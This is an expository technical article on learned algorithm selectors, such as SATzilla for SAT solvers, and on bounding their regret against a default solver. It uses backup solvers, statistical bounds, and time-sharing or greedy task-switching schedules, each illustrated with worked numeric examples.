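# Learned selectors with a default solver, and how far their losses can be bounded

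## What a learned selector is, and what regret to a default measures

A learned selector is a rule, fitted to data, that chooses which of several algorithms to use on each case. Computer scientists build such rules because one algorithm is seldom best on every case of a hard problem. One example is propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true, or showing that none exist. Thirty-five solvers entered the application track of the 2014 SAT Competition, and the best solved 77% of the 300 formulas. Choosing the right solver for each formula would have solved 92%, as Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues report in *ASlib* (2015), which introduced a public library of algorithm-selection data.

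A learned selector can do better on average than a plain, trusted algorithm, called the default, and still do far worse on some cases. The question is how much a system can lose by letting the selector choose, compared with always using the default. The same question comes up in databases that choose how to run a query, in services that send a prompt to either a small or a large language model, and in agents that can ask a person what to do.

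### Rice's formulation

Rice (1975) gave the problem its standard form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue technical report that was published in 1976. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* reproduces the version of his model that includes features. Each case x (the literature says "instance") has a vector of features f(x), which are numbers computed from the case, such as how many variables and clauses a formula has. A selection mapping S uses that vector to choose an algorithm A. Running A on x gives a performance p(A, x), which may have several components, and a norm reduces these to one number. When lower is better, as with running time, that number is a loss.

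The selector chooses from f(x) and not from x itself, so two cases with the same features always get the same algorithm.

The set of algorithms a selector chooses from is called its portfolio. In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) prefer to reserve the term for algorithms that run side by side, but the wider sense is common. Many selectors fit one regression model per member of the portfolio, predict each member's loss on the new case and choose the member with the lowest prediction. Others classify cases directly, or group similar cases and assign an algorithm to each group.

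*Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) still poses the problem this way. It justifies the need for selection by the No Free Lunch theorem, which under its assumptions rules out an algorithm that beats all others on every objective function. Kerschke and colleagues had already called that attribution incorrect, because the theorem needs arbitrary search landscapes, and the cases of nearly any problem of interest have compact descriptions that cannot produce them. If they are right, no theorem guarantees that a given portfolio will gain from selection, and researchers have to measure the gain.

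Bischl and colleagues state the goal as finding a mapping that optimises *expected* performance over cases from some distribution. This goal does not limit the loss in any one case, because a very large loss on one case in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its size to the average loss.

### Single best, virtual best and default

Two reference points frame most measurements. The single best solver is the one algorithm with the best overall performance when it handles every case. The virtual best solver is an imaginary oracle that picks the best member for each case and spends no time on the decision. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, place a selector between the two:

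gap score = (selector's total − virtual best's total) / (single best's total − virtual best's total)

A score of 0 means the selector performs as well as the oracle, a score of 1 means it performs as well as the single best solver, and a score above 1 means it performs worse than that solver.

Kerschke and colleagues cite selectors that close between 25% and 96% of the gap, and they treat the single best solver's loss as a natural ceiling for any "reasonable" selector. Nothing guarantees that a selector will stay below that ceiling. In the 2017 competition, the winner averaged 0.38 on this scale, but two of the eight entries exceeded the ceiling, averaging 2.10 and 2.51. In one scenario, where the task was to choose the best machine-learning algorithm for a data set, the organisers tried a simple selector of their own on 100 random test sets, and it did worse than the single best solver on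 18% of them.

The default is often the single best solver, which *Algorithm selection on a meta level* (Tornede, Gehring and colleagues, 2022) calls the "default baseline" of the field. But an operator may choose a different default because it has run for years without trouble, or because someone has proved a bound on its running time, even if the single best solver is faster on average.

### Two kinds of regret

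Write ℓ(i, a) for the loss of algorithm a on case i, d for the default, and aₜ for the algorithm that the system uses on the t-th of T cases. Then

regret to the default = Σₜ ℓ(iₜ, aₜ) − Σₜ ℓ(iₜ, d)

regret to the best = Σₜ ℓ(iₜ, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(iₜ, a)

The minimum in the second line runs over fixed members of the portfolio, so "the best" is the single member that would have done best on these T cases. Nobody knows which member that is until the cases are over. The single best solver of the competitions is similar, but the organisers identify it using training cases, and it may not be the best on later ones.

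Either regret can be negative, since a selector that switches well can beat every fixed member. Because the default is a member of the portfolio, the best member's total is at most the default's, so regret to the best is at least regret to the default. Any upper limit on regret to the best therefore also limits regret to the default, but this limit may be looser than necessary if the selector has put effort into trying to match members that nobody relied on.

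The system's loss should include the time spent computing features, which the default doesn't need when run alone. This overhead can be large. Lindauer and colleagues note that certain features take more than half of the time budget on some industrial SAT formulas. Bischl and colleagues describe a collection of random formulas on which one group of features took 8.79 seconds on average when the computation succeeded, and the computation failed on 37% of the formulas. A selector that computes features and then picks the default has positive regret even when the default was the right choice.

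### A selector that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose there are 1,000 cases and two algorithms. The default takes 10 seconds on every case. A specialist takes 1 second on 990 of them and 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, on the other 10. A selector correctly sends the 990 cases to the specialist and 9 of the other 10 to the default, but wrongly sends the last one to the specialist. Ignoring the time needed to compute features, the total is 990 + 90 + 100,000 = 101,080 seconds.

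| Strategy | Share of best picks | Total time | Regret to the default | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 1.0% | 10,000 s | 0 s | 1 |
| Always the specialist | 99.0% | 1,000,990 s | 990,990 s | 112.2 |
| Selector with one mistake | 99.9% | 101,080 s | 91,080 s | 11.2 |
| Virtual best solver | 100% | 1,090 s | −8,910 s | 0 |

The selector picks the faster algorithm in 999 of 1,000 cases, but its total running time is ten times that of always using the default, which is faster in only 10 cases. Each correct use of the specialist saves 9 seconds, while the one mistake adds 99,990 seconds, so it would take 11,110 correct uses of the specialist to make up for it.

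The numbers are invented, but the lopsidedness is typical of solvers, whose running times tend to have heavy tails, with a few runs lasting far longer than the rest. Lindauer and colleagues therefore weight each case by how much the best choice would gain there. The choice hardly matters when all the solvers perform about equally, but it decides whether the case gets solved when all but one time out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives the same reason for using regression to predict performance instead of predicting only which solver will win, since regression takes account of how much a wrong selection loses.

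A selector can also have high accuracy even if it always chooses the same solver. *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (2026) tested a selection rule, based on predicted cost, for a family of binary optimisation problems. The rule named the solver labelled best on 85 of 90 new cases, as did a rule that always named the same solver.

### What a bound can promise

An additive bound has the form "at most B more than the default", and a multiplicative bound has the form "at most c times the default". A factor of 2 allows 10 extra seconds when the default needs 10 seconds, and an extra day when it needs a day. An additive allowance of one hour is very generous in the first case and strict in the second.

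Either form of bound can apply to a single case or to a total. A bound on every case carries over to the total. An allowance of b per case becomes Tb over T cases, and a factor of c on each case is a factor of c on the sum. A bound on the total does not carry over to each case, because gains on some cases can offset losses on others. In the example, the 990 good picks save 8,910 seconds, so one hard case could take that much longer than with the default and total regret would still be zero. A bound on the total therefore suits someone who pays for machine time by the month, but not someone waiting for that one case.

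Guarantees also differ in how often they hold. Suppose the selector instead handles every easy case correctly and makes an independent mistake on each of the ten hard cases with probability 0.5%. Its expected total is about 6,090 seconds, well below the default's 10,000. With probability 95% it makes no mistakes and needs 1,090 seconds, which is a strong high-probability guarantee. In the remaining 5% of batches it needs at least 101,080 seconds. The lowest limit that always holds is 1,000,990 seconds, the total when it gets all ten hard cases wrong.

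The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee also depends on where the probability comes from. It may come from random choices inside the algorithm, which the designer controls, or from the assumption that future cases follow the same distribution as past ones, which nobody controls. A guarantee that relies on this assumption no longer holds when the distribution changes.

A good score on a benchmark is weaker than any of these. Lindauer and colleagues reran the 2017 winner with 1,500 random seeds on a scenario where it had done very well, and found that a result as good as its official one had a probability of under half a percent. With its median result on that scenario, it would have come third overall.

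### What the system gets to see

A system that learns as it goes also depends on the feedback it gets after each round. With full feedback it learns the loss of every member of the portfolio, while with partial feedback, also called bandit feedback, it learns only the loss of the member it used.

Benchmark libraries come close to full feedback, because someone has already run the algorithms on the cases and stored the results. Live systems rarely have this, since running other solvers on a formula that one has already solved, just to time them, would waste computing time. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) therefore models selection as a sequence of rounds with partial feedback. In each round, the learner either tries an algorithm it has little data on, risking a large loss, or uses one that has performed well so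 far. Feedback may be incomplete even for the algorithm it runs. If the operator stops every run at a cutoff, a stopped run shows only that the true time was longer. Treating the cutoff as the true time can make the learner systematically underestimate how slow an algorithm is.

Under partial feedback, the system cannot compute its regret to the default on cases where it chose another solver, because the default was not run. When the specialist has been running for a day, the operator does not know whether the default would have needed ten seconds or two days.

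### Why a one-shot choice has no useful bound

Bischl and colleagues point out that a system that picks a single algorithm cannot recover if its choice performs badly.

If a selector computes features, picks one member and runs nothing else, and nothing is known about how much the members' losses can differ, then its regret to the default has no finite bound unless it always picks the default. Suppose it picks a member a other than the default d for some feature vector φ. Features summarise a case, so many cases can share φ, and the training data contain only some of them. For any number B, however large, there may be another case j with features φ on which d takes 10 seconds and a takes 10 + B. The selector picks a again, and its regret on j is B. No finite allowance covers every B, and no finite factor does either, because the default's own loss stays at 10 seconds. Choosing at random doesn't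 help, because a selector that picks a with probability p > 0 has expected regret pB on j, which also grows without limit.

Richer features leave fewer cases sharing the same φ, so the selector makes fewer mistakes, but they don't limit how much it can lose on each one. *Algorithm Selection for Search* cites a 2003 proof by Guo that the selection problem is undecidable in general, so no procedure can get every choice right, even one that receives the entire case.

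Suppose instead that no member can be worse than the default by more than G, so that ℓ(i, a) − ℓ(i, d) ≤ G for every case i and every member a. Then regret on one case is at most G. This bound holds for every selector, even one that picks at random, so training contributes nothing to it.

A cutoff creates such a G artificially. With a cutoff of 1,000 seconds, the mistake in the example wastes 1,000 seconds and leaves a case unsolved that the default would have solved in ten. The usual score, PAR10, counts an unsolved case as ten times the cutoff. On that score the selector totals 11,080 and the default 10,000, so the selector still loses, but the loss looks much smaller. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* goes further by scoring an algorithm on its average probability of beating the others. A wrong pick can then lose at most 1, and an algorithm that always finishes just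 behind its rivals scores the same as one that always finishes far behind. A bound on such a score is useful only to the extent that the score reflects the losses that matter.

A system can limit the losses from bad selections in three ways. First, it can run more than one solver. Kerschke and colleagues note that running several selected algorithms in parallel limits the damage from poor selections. If the default always gets half of the machine's time, it finishes a 10-second case within 20 seconds, whatever else is running. Second, the system can limit the total loss over many rounds rather than the loss on each case, by learning from the losses it sees and shifting back towards the default when the learned choice does badly. Third, it can keep using the default until tests have shown that the learned choice is at least as good, which requires data and the assumption that later cases will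 resemble the tested ones.

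## From 1976: learned selectors with a backup solver

Rice's model of 1976 has no default solver. It assumes that the features are available and that the chosen algorithm will finish. In practice, most people with hard formulas timed every candidate on a sample and then used the single best solver for every formula, which Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008), in *SATzilla*, call the "winner-take-all" approach. Their program SATzilla, which first entered the SAT Competition in 2003, selects a solver for each formula but keeps a backup for when selection fails.

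### How SATzilla handles a formula

The version that competed in 2007 works through these steps:

1. One or two pre-solvers run for a few seconds each. If one of them solves the formula, the work ends here.
2. The program computes 48 features, with a limit of 60 seconds. Some are simple counts, and others come from brief trial runs of solvers.
3. If the feature computation fails or runs out of time, the backup solver gets the formula, and the program makes no prediction.
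4. Otherwise, a separate regression model for each solver predicts the logarithm of its running time.
5. The solver with the lowest predicted time runs. If it crashes, the solver with the next lowest prediction takes over.

The backup solver therefore covers failures of the feature step, while a crashed run goes to the runner-up.

Xu and colleagues split their formulas into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 40:30:30. In 2007 they chose the pre-solvers by hand. The solver March_dl04 solved 47.8% of the random formulas within 5 seconds. They added 2 seconds of SAPS, which solved 28.8% of the rest and whose running times had almost no correlation with March_dl04's. A later version automates the choice by trying 288 combinations of pre-solvers, time limits and running orders. It builds the rest of the system around each combination and keeps the one that does best on the validation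 set.

The backup is the solver that does best on validation formulas that the pre-solvers leave unsolved and whose features take too long to compute. If there are too few such formulas, the single best solver becomes the backup. Feature computation never timed out on random or handmade formulas, so the backup for both was the single best solver, March_dl04. It timed out on 19% of the industrial formulas, and Eureka did best on those. Eureka also became the backup for the mixture of all three categories, although March_dl04 was the single best solver there.

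SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze in 2007, against more than 30 solvers. Xu and colleagues then added newer solvers and training data, and compared the improved versions with individual solvers on test formulas that at least one of 19 candidates could solve within 1,200 seconds:

| Formulas | Best single solver: solved | Average time | SATzilla: solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
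| Random | 78.4% | 351 s | 97.8% | 84 s |
| Handmade | 72.4% | 408 s | 95.6% | 131 s |
| Industrial | 85.9% | 282 s | 93.1% | 233 s |
| All three | 62.9% | 509 s | 92.9% | 172 s |

The averages count an unsolved formula as 1,200 seconds and include the time SATzilla spends on pre-solvers and features.

### What the backup bounds

In the 2007 design for industrial formulas, one pre-solver runs for 2 seconds and feature computation is limited to 60 seconds. If the feature step fails, the backup solver therefore starts after at most 62 seconds. If the backup is also the default, regret relative to the default on that formula is at most 62 seconds. Under an overall cutoff of 1,200 seconds, this delay can still leave a formula unsolved. For example, a formula that takes the backup 1,150 seconds would miss the cutoff after the full 62-second delay.

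To avoid some of this delay, the 2009 version first predicts how long the features will take to compute and goes straight to the backup solver if the prediction exceeds two minutes (Nikolić, Marić and Janičić, 2011, *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*).

The design does not limit the loss from a confident wrong prediction. Once the chosen solver is running, the program replaces it only if it crashes. A solver predicted to finish in 20 seconds can therefore run until the cutoff, even if the backup would have solved the formula in ten. In the industrial tests, the improved SATzilla chose the solver Minisat 2.0 for 12.3% of the formulas left after pre-solving, and Minisat solved only 68.2% of them. Some other candidate could have solved nearly all of the rest, though not necessarily one that SATzilla had kept in its portfolio.

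Local search solvers carry the largest risk. They look for values that make a formula true but cannot prove that none exist, so on an unsatisfiable formula they run until stopped. Xu and colleagues therefore used them at first only as pre-solvers. They later allowed local search solvers as main solvers too, because improved versions of their selector predict a competition score instead of running time, and any unsolved formula scores zero. Without a cutoff, a local search solver chosen for an unsatisfiable formula would cause an infinite loss, but with this score it gets zero, the same as a solver that needed one more second than the cutoff allowed.

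A backup can also handle unfamiliar cases. Nikolić and colleagues describe ISAC, a 2010 system that groups its training cases into clusters by their features. If a new case is too far from the nearest cluster's centre, ISAC uses the configuration that did best on the whole training set. This doesn't help when a case has ordinary features but the chosen configuration still takes days to solve it.

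### Weighting mistakes by the time they waste

A selector trained as a plain classifier treats all wrong choices as equally bad. Cost-sensitive training instead charges each choice for the loss it adds:

cost of choosing a on case i = ℓ(i, a) − min_b ℓ(i, b)

The selector is then fitted to minimize the total penalty. *Hydra-MIP* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) introduced a classifier that penalizes some mistakes more than others, for integer programming, and *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) applied the approach to 31 SAT solvers. Bischl, Mersmann and colleagues, in *Algorithm selection based on exploratory landscape analysis and cost-sensitive learning*, based the penalties on each algorithm's expected running time. The older SATzilla models predicted the logarithm of running time. This took some account of the size of a mistake, but mistaking 1,000 seconds for 10 counted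 the same in training as mistaking 100,000 for 1,000.

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the default always takes 10 seconds, while the specialist takes 1 second on 990 cases and 100,000 seconds on the other ten. If the features cannot separate the two kinds of case, the selector must choose the same solver for all of them. A plain classifier chooses the specialist, which is the right label 99% of the time. Cost-sensitive training counts the time lost relative to the faster solver, which is 10 × 99,990 = 999,900 seconds for the specialist and 990 × 9 = 8,910 seconds for the default, so it chooses the default.

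This result depends on the recorded times. If the operator stops training runs after C seconds and records C as the running time, the penalty for choosing the specialist falls to 10 × (C − 10). This is less than 8,910 for any cutoff below 901 seconds, so cost-sensitive training also chooses the specialist. If the operator instead records a stopped run as ten times the cutoff, this threshold falls to about 90 seconds.

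The training data must also include the cases where a wrong choice causes a large loss, because weighting cannot help with mistakes that never appear in training. If these cases make up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### How many training cases are enough

Gupta and Roughgarden (2017), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, treat selection as a problem in statistical learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Cases come independently from an unknown distribution, and every loss lies between 0 and H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of every algorithm in a set on m training cases is within ε of its expected loss, provided that

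m ≥ c (H/ε)² (p + ln(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and p is the pseudo-dimension of the set, a measure of how varied its members' behaviour can be. The algorithm with the lowest training average then has an expected loss at most 2ε above the lowest in the set, because its average may be too low by up to ε and the best algorithm's too high by up to ε.

The proof starts from the fact that the average of many independent losses is unlikely to be far from its expectation. With several algorithms, the probability that at least one average is far off is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of algorithms. For an infinite set, pseudo-dimension replaces this count. It is the largest number of cases on which the set's algorithms can produce every possible pattern of losses above and below some fixed choice of thresholds, one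 per case. For a finite set, it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the set's size.

For seven solvers with a cutoff of 1,200 seconds and 2,000 independent training cases, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on averages) puts all seven training averages within 45 seconds of their expectations with probability 95%. That is precise enough to detect large differences between solvers, but not small ones.

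The same theory covers selectors, since a rule that maps features to algorithms also has a loss on each case. If the features can take only F different values, the pseudo-dimension of the set of rules is at most F times that of the set of algorithms. For continuous features, Gupta and Roughgarden bound the number of cases needed to learn a good predictor of running time, but this does not by itself bound the loss of a selector that uses the predictor.

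These results also imply a bound on expected regret to the default. Suppose that "always use the default" is one of the allowed selection rules, and that training finds the rule with the lowest average loss. That rule's average loss cannot exceed the default's, so the selector's expected regret to the default is at most 2ε per case. The argument fails if the training procedure returns a worse rule or if the cases are not independent draws from one distribution.

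### Selection when anyone may choose the sequence

Gupta and Roughgarden also study a setting where cases follow no assumed distribution and can arrive in any order. The learner picks an algorithm before each case and tries to keep its average regret relative to the best single algorithm close to zero. With a finite portfolio A, this is possible for every sequence of cases. If the learner can evaluate every algorithm on every case, known methods achieve expected average regret of order √(log|A| / m) after m cases.

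It can be impossible to bound a selector's losses when it chooses among infinitely many algorithms. Gupta and Roughgarden prove this for greedy methods that try to choose vertices with a large total weight from a graph, with no two joined by an edge. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the method avoids vertices with many neighbours. For any interval of ρ, they construct a graph on which the method scores 1 if ρ is inside the interval and almost 0 if it is outside.

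An adversary can then present a sequence of graphs in which each new interval lies at a random position inside the last one and is 1/n as long, where n is the maximum number of vertices. Even a learner that knows this scheme has at most about a 1/n chance of picking a good ρ for the next graph. But any value inside the final interval would have scored 1 on every graph, so the learner's average regret is close to 1, the largest possible.

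The adversary needs extremely precise weights to do this. If every weight has some random noise, the values of ρ at which the method changes its behaviour are unlikely to lie very close together. A learner can then use a fine but finite grid of values. Gupta and Roughgarden prove that its average regret is at most an inverse polynomial in n, which is small for large graphs. Their impossibility result concerns regret to the best, not regret to a default, which a learner can keep at zero by always using the default.

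### Larger portfolios overfit

Adding algorithms to a portfolio makes it likelier that one of them suits a new case, but also gives the selector more ways to fit accidents of the training data. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, bound this effect when the same N training cases determine both the portfolio and the selector. With high probability, the gap between average training performance and expected performance is at most of order

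H √((d + k log t) / N)

up to logarithmic factors. Here k is the size of the portfolio and d is the complexity of the selector (not the default, as in earlier formulas). The members are settings of one numerical parameter, and on any single case performance is a step function of that parameter with at most t steps.

The proof relies on these steps. On N cases, the parameter's range divides into at most Nt intervals within which no case's result changes. The k settings in a portfolio can therefore fall into these intervals in at most (Nt)ᵏ ways, and the logarithm of that number contributes the term that grows with k. The selector's complexity limits the number of ways it can divide the cases among the k settings, which contributes d.

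Balcan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as order H √((d + k) / N), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible. For large k, their example uses a fixed selector that divides the cases into k groups. Training involves choosing only one setting for each group, but small changes to these settings can produce any pattern of successes and failures on k chosen cases. A large portfolio can therefore lead to overfitting even when the selector is simple.

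The table shows how the upper bound grows for N = 10,000, t = 100 and H = 1. The middle column keeps d at 10. The last column is for a selector that compares linear predictions from ten features. Balcan and colleagues show that d grows with k for this kind of selector. Since the calculation leaves out unknown constants, only the ratios within a column are meaningful.

| Portfolio size k | d fixed at 10 | Linear selector, ten features |
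|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.148 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 20 | 0.101 | 0.339 |
| 50 | 0.155 | 0.578 |

Going from 5 to 20 members multiplies the gap by about 1.8 in the middle column and 2.3 in the last. To keep the gap unchanged, the designer would need about three times as many training cases with the fixed d and five times as many with the linear selector.

Balcan and colleagues observed the same effect in CPLEX, a commercial solver for integer programs. With 200,000 training cases, test performance kept improving as they added settings, up to ten, but it fell further behind training performance. With at most 1,000 training cases and up to 20 settings, test performance eventually got worse as they added settings.

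None of these bounds limits the loss on a single case. With a cutoff of 1,200 seconds, an average excess of 45 seconds could mean losing the full 1,200 on 3.75% of cases and nothing on the rest. The bounds are also proportional to H, so they become infinite if the loss has no upper limit.

### When the cases change

The statistical bounds no longer apply when new cases come from a different distribution. Kotthoff (2012) warns in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* that an unrepresentative sample makes it unlikely that one will find even a good selector.

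Nikolić and colleagues ran SATzilla 2009 on formulas from that year's SAT Competition that had not appeared in earlier contests. It solved 513 of 894, while MXC08, the best single solver on the training set, solved 243. On the industrial formulas, however, MXC08 solved 82 and SATzilla only 70. Nikolić and colleagues' own selector, which copies the best choice for the most similar training formulas, solved 80. On industrial formulas repeated from earlier contests, the version that uses only the single most similar formula solved 80 and MXC08 solved 65, presumably because the selector could often find the same formula in its training data. Nikolić and colleagues suspect that the new formulas differed from the training set. A backup solver that runs only when feature computation fails would not help here, because features can be easy to compute on an unfamiliar formula.

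Later studies found similar problems in other areas. In numerical optimisation, *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models* (2024) reports that selectors tend to do much better when the training and test distributions match, and that users often don't know which distribution they will face. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) trains a selector to choose learning algorithms for data that will shift after training, but acknowledges that the selector's performance isn't guaranteed on shifts outside the range it was trained on. *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (2024) is less discouraging. Models that also received predefined features of the algorithms kept an advantage over other models when the set of algorithms changed, and changes in the problems had a weaker effect.

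The clearest failure is in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, which tested performance predictions on families of functions missing from the training data. Each model trained on 23 functions and made predictions for a 24th. The median R² was negative in all 36 conditions, from −0.94 to −0.16, so the predictions were worse than using the average of the true values. The study's remedies for other kinds of shift did not make the median positive. A negative R² does not show how much a selector would lose to a default, because a selector can still choose well from poor predictions if they rank the algorithms correctly.

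## From 1997: running the default alongside the learned choice

SATzilla's backup solver cannot help once a wrongly chosen solver is running, because by then the backup is idle. A simple remedy is to run the default alongside the learned choice and stop when either finds an answer.

*An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) proposed combining algorithms into portfolios, an idea taken from finance. Huberman and Lukose's patent on the method, *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, describes two procedures that always give a correct answer but take an unpredictable time. The procedures split one processor's time between them, and the run ends when either finishes. The finishing time for each split has a mean and a standard deviation, and Huberman and Lukose treat the standard deviation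 as the split's risk. They look for splits that no other split beats on both measures.

Suppose a randomised solver takes 1 second with probability 90% and 100 seconds otherwise. Its mean is 10.9 seconds and its standard deviation is 29.7. If two independent copies each get half the processor, the first to finish takes 2 seconds with probability 99% and 200 seconds otherwise. The mean falls to about 4 seconds and the standard deviation to 19.7, but the slowest run takes twice as long. Watt's *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes* shows more generally that running tasks in parallel can have a lower expected time than any serial order, even on one processor.

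In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, first presented in 1997, Gomes and Selman (2013) studied which solvers to combine. Their task was to fill in a 20 × 20 Latin square, in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. One randomised search strategy was better at finding a solution almost at once, and another was better when the search took longer. With two processors, two copies of the second strategy had the lowest mean and standard deviation of search time. With five, a mixture had a lower mean but a slightly higher standard deviation. With twenty, the best portfolio consisted entirely of copies of the first strategy, because at least one copy was likely to find a solution quickly. The portfolio with the best average may therefore leave out the default solver, and it then offers no protection against doing worse than the default.

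### The time-sharing bound

Suppose the default gets a share b of one processor, with b between 0 and 1, and the learned choice gets 1 − b. After t seconds on the clock, the default has had bt seconds of processor time, so it finishes at t = T_default / b, where T_default is its running time alone. The learned choice finishes at T_learned / (1 − b) for the same reason. The system stops at the earlier of these times, so

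finishing time ≤ min( T_default / b, T_learned / (1 − b) )

This ignores the small overhead of switching between programs. The finishing time can be lower than the right-hand side if one program crashes and the other gets the whole processor.

Because the first term does not contain T_learned, the system never takes more than 1/b times as long as the default, even if the learned choice would run forever. This bound holds on every case, without training data, assumptions about where cases come from or a limit on the losses. A selector that runs only one solver has no such bound. The drawback is that when the learned choice is right, it takes 1/(1 − b) times as long as it would if run alone.

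In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the selector alone took 101,080 seconds because of one mistake, and the default alone took 10,000. Suppose the system runs the default alongside the specialist whenever the selector picks the specialist, and otherwise gives the default the whole processor. With b = 1/2, the 990 easy cases take 2 seconds each, the nine hard cases that go straight to the default take 10 seconds each, and the misjudged case takes 20 seconds, for a total of 2,090 seconds. With b = 0.1, the total falls to 1,100 + 90 + 100 = 1,290 seconds, but the misjudged case takes ten times as long as it would with the default alone.

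To guarantee at most (1 + e) times the default's time, the designer sets

b = 1 / (1 + e)

The learned choice gets the remaining e/(1 + e) of the processor and runs (1 + e)/e times slower.

| Default's share b | Worst case, relative to the default | Slowdown of the learned choice | Total for the 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.11 times | 1,290 s |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2,090 s |
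| 0.8 | 1.25 times | 5 times | 5,053 s |
| 0.909 | 1.1 times | 11 times | 10,991 s |

The last row is worse than using the default alone. At that share, the learned choice saves time only if it is more than 11 times as fast as the default, but the specialist is just ten times as fast. A tight guarantee of this kind is therefore useful only when the learned choice can be much faster than the default.

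The selector saves little time when the default has a large share. If the system dropped the selector and ran both solvers on all 1,000 cases, it would need 2,180 seconds with b = 1/2, 90 more than with the selector. With b = 0.1 it would need 2,100 seconds instead of 1,290, because each of the ten hard cases would take 100 seconds.

No other fixed way of dividing one processor improves both factors at once. Suppose a schedule always finishes within c times the default's time and within c′ times the learned choice's time, however long those times are. By every time t, the default must have run for at least t/c seconds and the learned choice for at least t/c′. Their total is at most t seconds, so 1/c + 1/c′ ≤ 1. If the default gets a fixed share b of the processor and the learned choice gets the rest, then c = 1/b and c′ = 1/(1 − b), which meets this limit exactly.

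### Schedules that change over time

A designer who knows something about typical running times can do better than fixed shares by running the learned choice alone for B seconds and then, if it hasn't solved the case, switching to the default. SATzilla does much the same with its pre-solvers. The system finishes at most B seconds later than the default alone would on any case, so the bound is additive instead of multiplicative.

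Petrik (2005), in *Learning Parallel Portfolios of Algorithms*, tries to learn good schedules of both kinds from training cases. For example, three algorithms for the travelling salesman problem might get 30%, 50% and 20% of the processor, or take three-second turns in a set order. Gomes and Selman (2001), in *Algorithm portfolios*, had already looked for the best portfolio, but assumed that each algorithm's distribution of running times was the same on every case.

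*Combining Multiple Heuristics* (Sayag, Fine and Mansour, 2006) gave methods for finding the best schedule of either kind for a set of training cases with known running times. It also proved that the best schedule of turns is never worse than the best fixed shares. Given any fixed shares, a schedule of turns can take the cases in the order in which the shares would finish them, each time running only the solver that finishes the next case. When a case finishes, no solver has had more time than it would have had under fixed shares, so no case finishes later. The schedule saves the time that fixed shares give to runs that are not about to finish a case.

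Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007), in *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online*, call a schedule of turns a task-switching schedule. It specifies which solver runs during each unit of time, and a solver that gets another turn continues where it stopped. They build the schedule greedily: at each step, they choose the solver and the amount of extra time that maximise the number of training cases solved per second.

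In the 1,000-case example, the rule first runs the specialist for 1 second, which solves 990 cases. It then runs the default for 10 seconds on each of the other ten, which solves them. The total is 990 + 10 × 11 = 1,100 seconds without any selector, and no case takes more than 1.1 times as long as with the default. Fixed shares needed 10,991 seconds for the same worst-case factor. The schedule's total is so low because the specialist needs exactly 1 second on every easy case. If a new easy case took the specialist 1.1 seconds, the schedule would stop the specialist 0.1 seconds before it finished, and the default would have to start the case from the beginning.

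### Why the greedy total is at most four times the best

Streeter and colleagues prove that the greedy schedule's total time on the training cases is at most four times that of the best possible schedule. Always running the default is also a schedule, so the greedy total is at most four times the default's total.

Let R be the number of unsolved cases at the start of a greedy step, Δ the length of the step and s the number of cases it solves per second. At most R cases are waiting during the step, so it adds at most RΔ to the total. Since s is the highest rate available, the best schedule cannot solve those R cases at an average rate above s from its own start. It therefore takes at least R/(2s) seconds to get down to R/2 unsolved cases.

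The total time of the best schedule equals the area under the graph of its unsolved cases over time. For each greedy step, a rectangle fits under that graph with width R/(2s) and height sΔ/2, which is half the number of cases the step solves. The rectangles do not overlap, and each has area RΔ/4. Their combined area is at least a quarter of the greedy schedule's total time, so the best schedule's total time is also at least a quarter of it.

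Finding a schedule guaranteed to be within a factor below 4 of the best is NP-hard when the number of solvers can grow, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Streeter and colleagues show this with solvers that each solve a case either in one unit of time or never. A schedule is then an ordering of the solvers, and the aim is to reach each case's first successful solver as early as possible on average. This is the min-sum set cover problem, for which Feige, Lovász and Tetali had proved the same limit in 2004. With only a few solvers, the best schedule can be found by computing a shortest path through a grid whose points represent how long each solver has run. For two solvers from the 2005 SAT Competition, the best schedule's average time was about 0.1% lower than the greedy one's.

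### Learning a schedule from past cases

A schedule fitted to training cases also has to work on new ones. Suppose there are k solvers, each of which may use up to B units of time on a case, and no schedule takes longer than c* on any case. Streeter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training average of every schedule is within ε of its expected time if the number m of independent training cases satisfies

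m ≥ ½ (c*/ε)² ( ln(2/δ) + k ln(B + 1) )

Their proof uses the same grid. A schedule's time on a case is the number of grid points it passes before the case is solved, which is at most c*. So it is enough to estimate the fraction of cases still unsolved at each of the (B + 1)ᵏ points to within ε/c*. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a larger error at one point, and adding up these probabilities bounds the chance of a larger error at any point.

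For two solvers with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, c* is at most 2,000. The formula then requires about 3,500 training cases to get within 100 seconds with probability 95%. Like the bounds for selectors, the result applies to averages and does not hold if new cases come from a different distribution.

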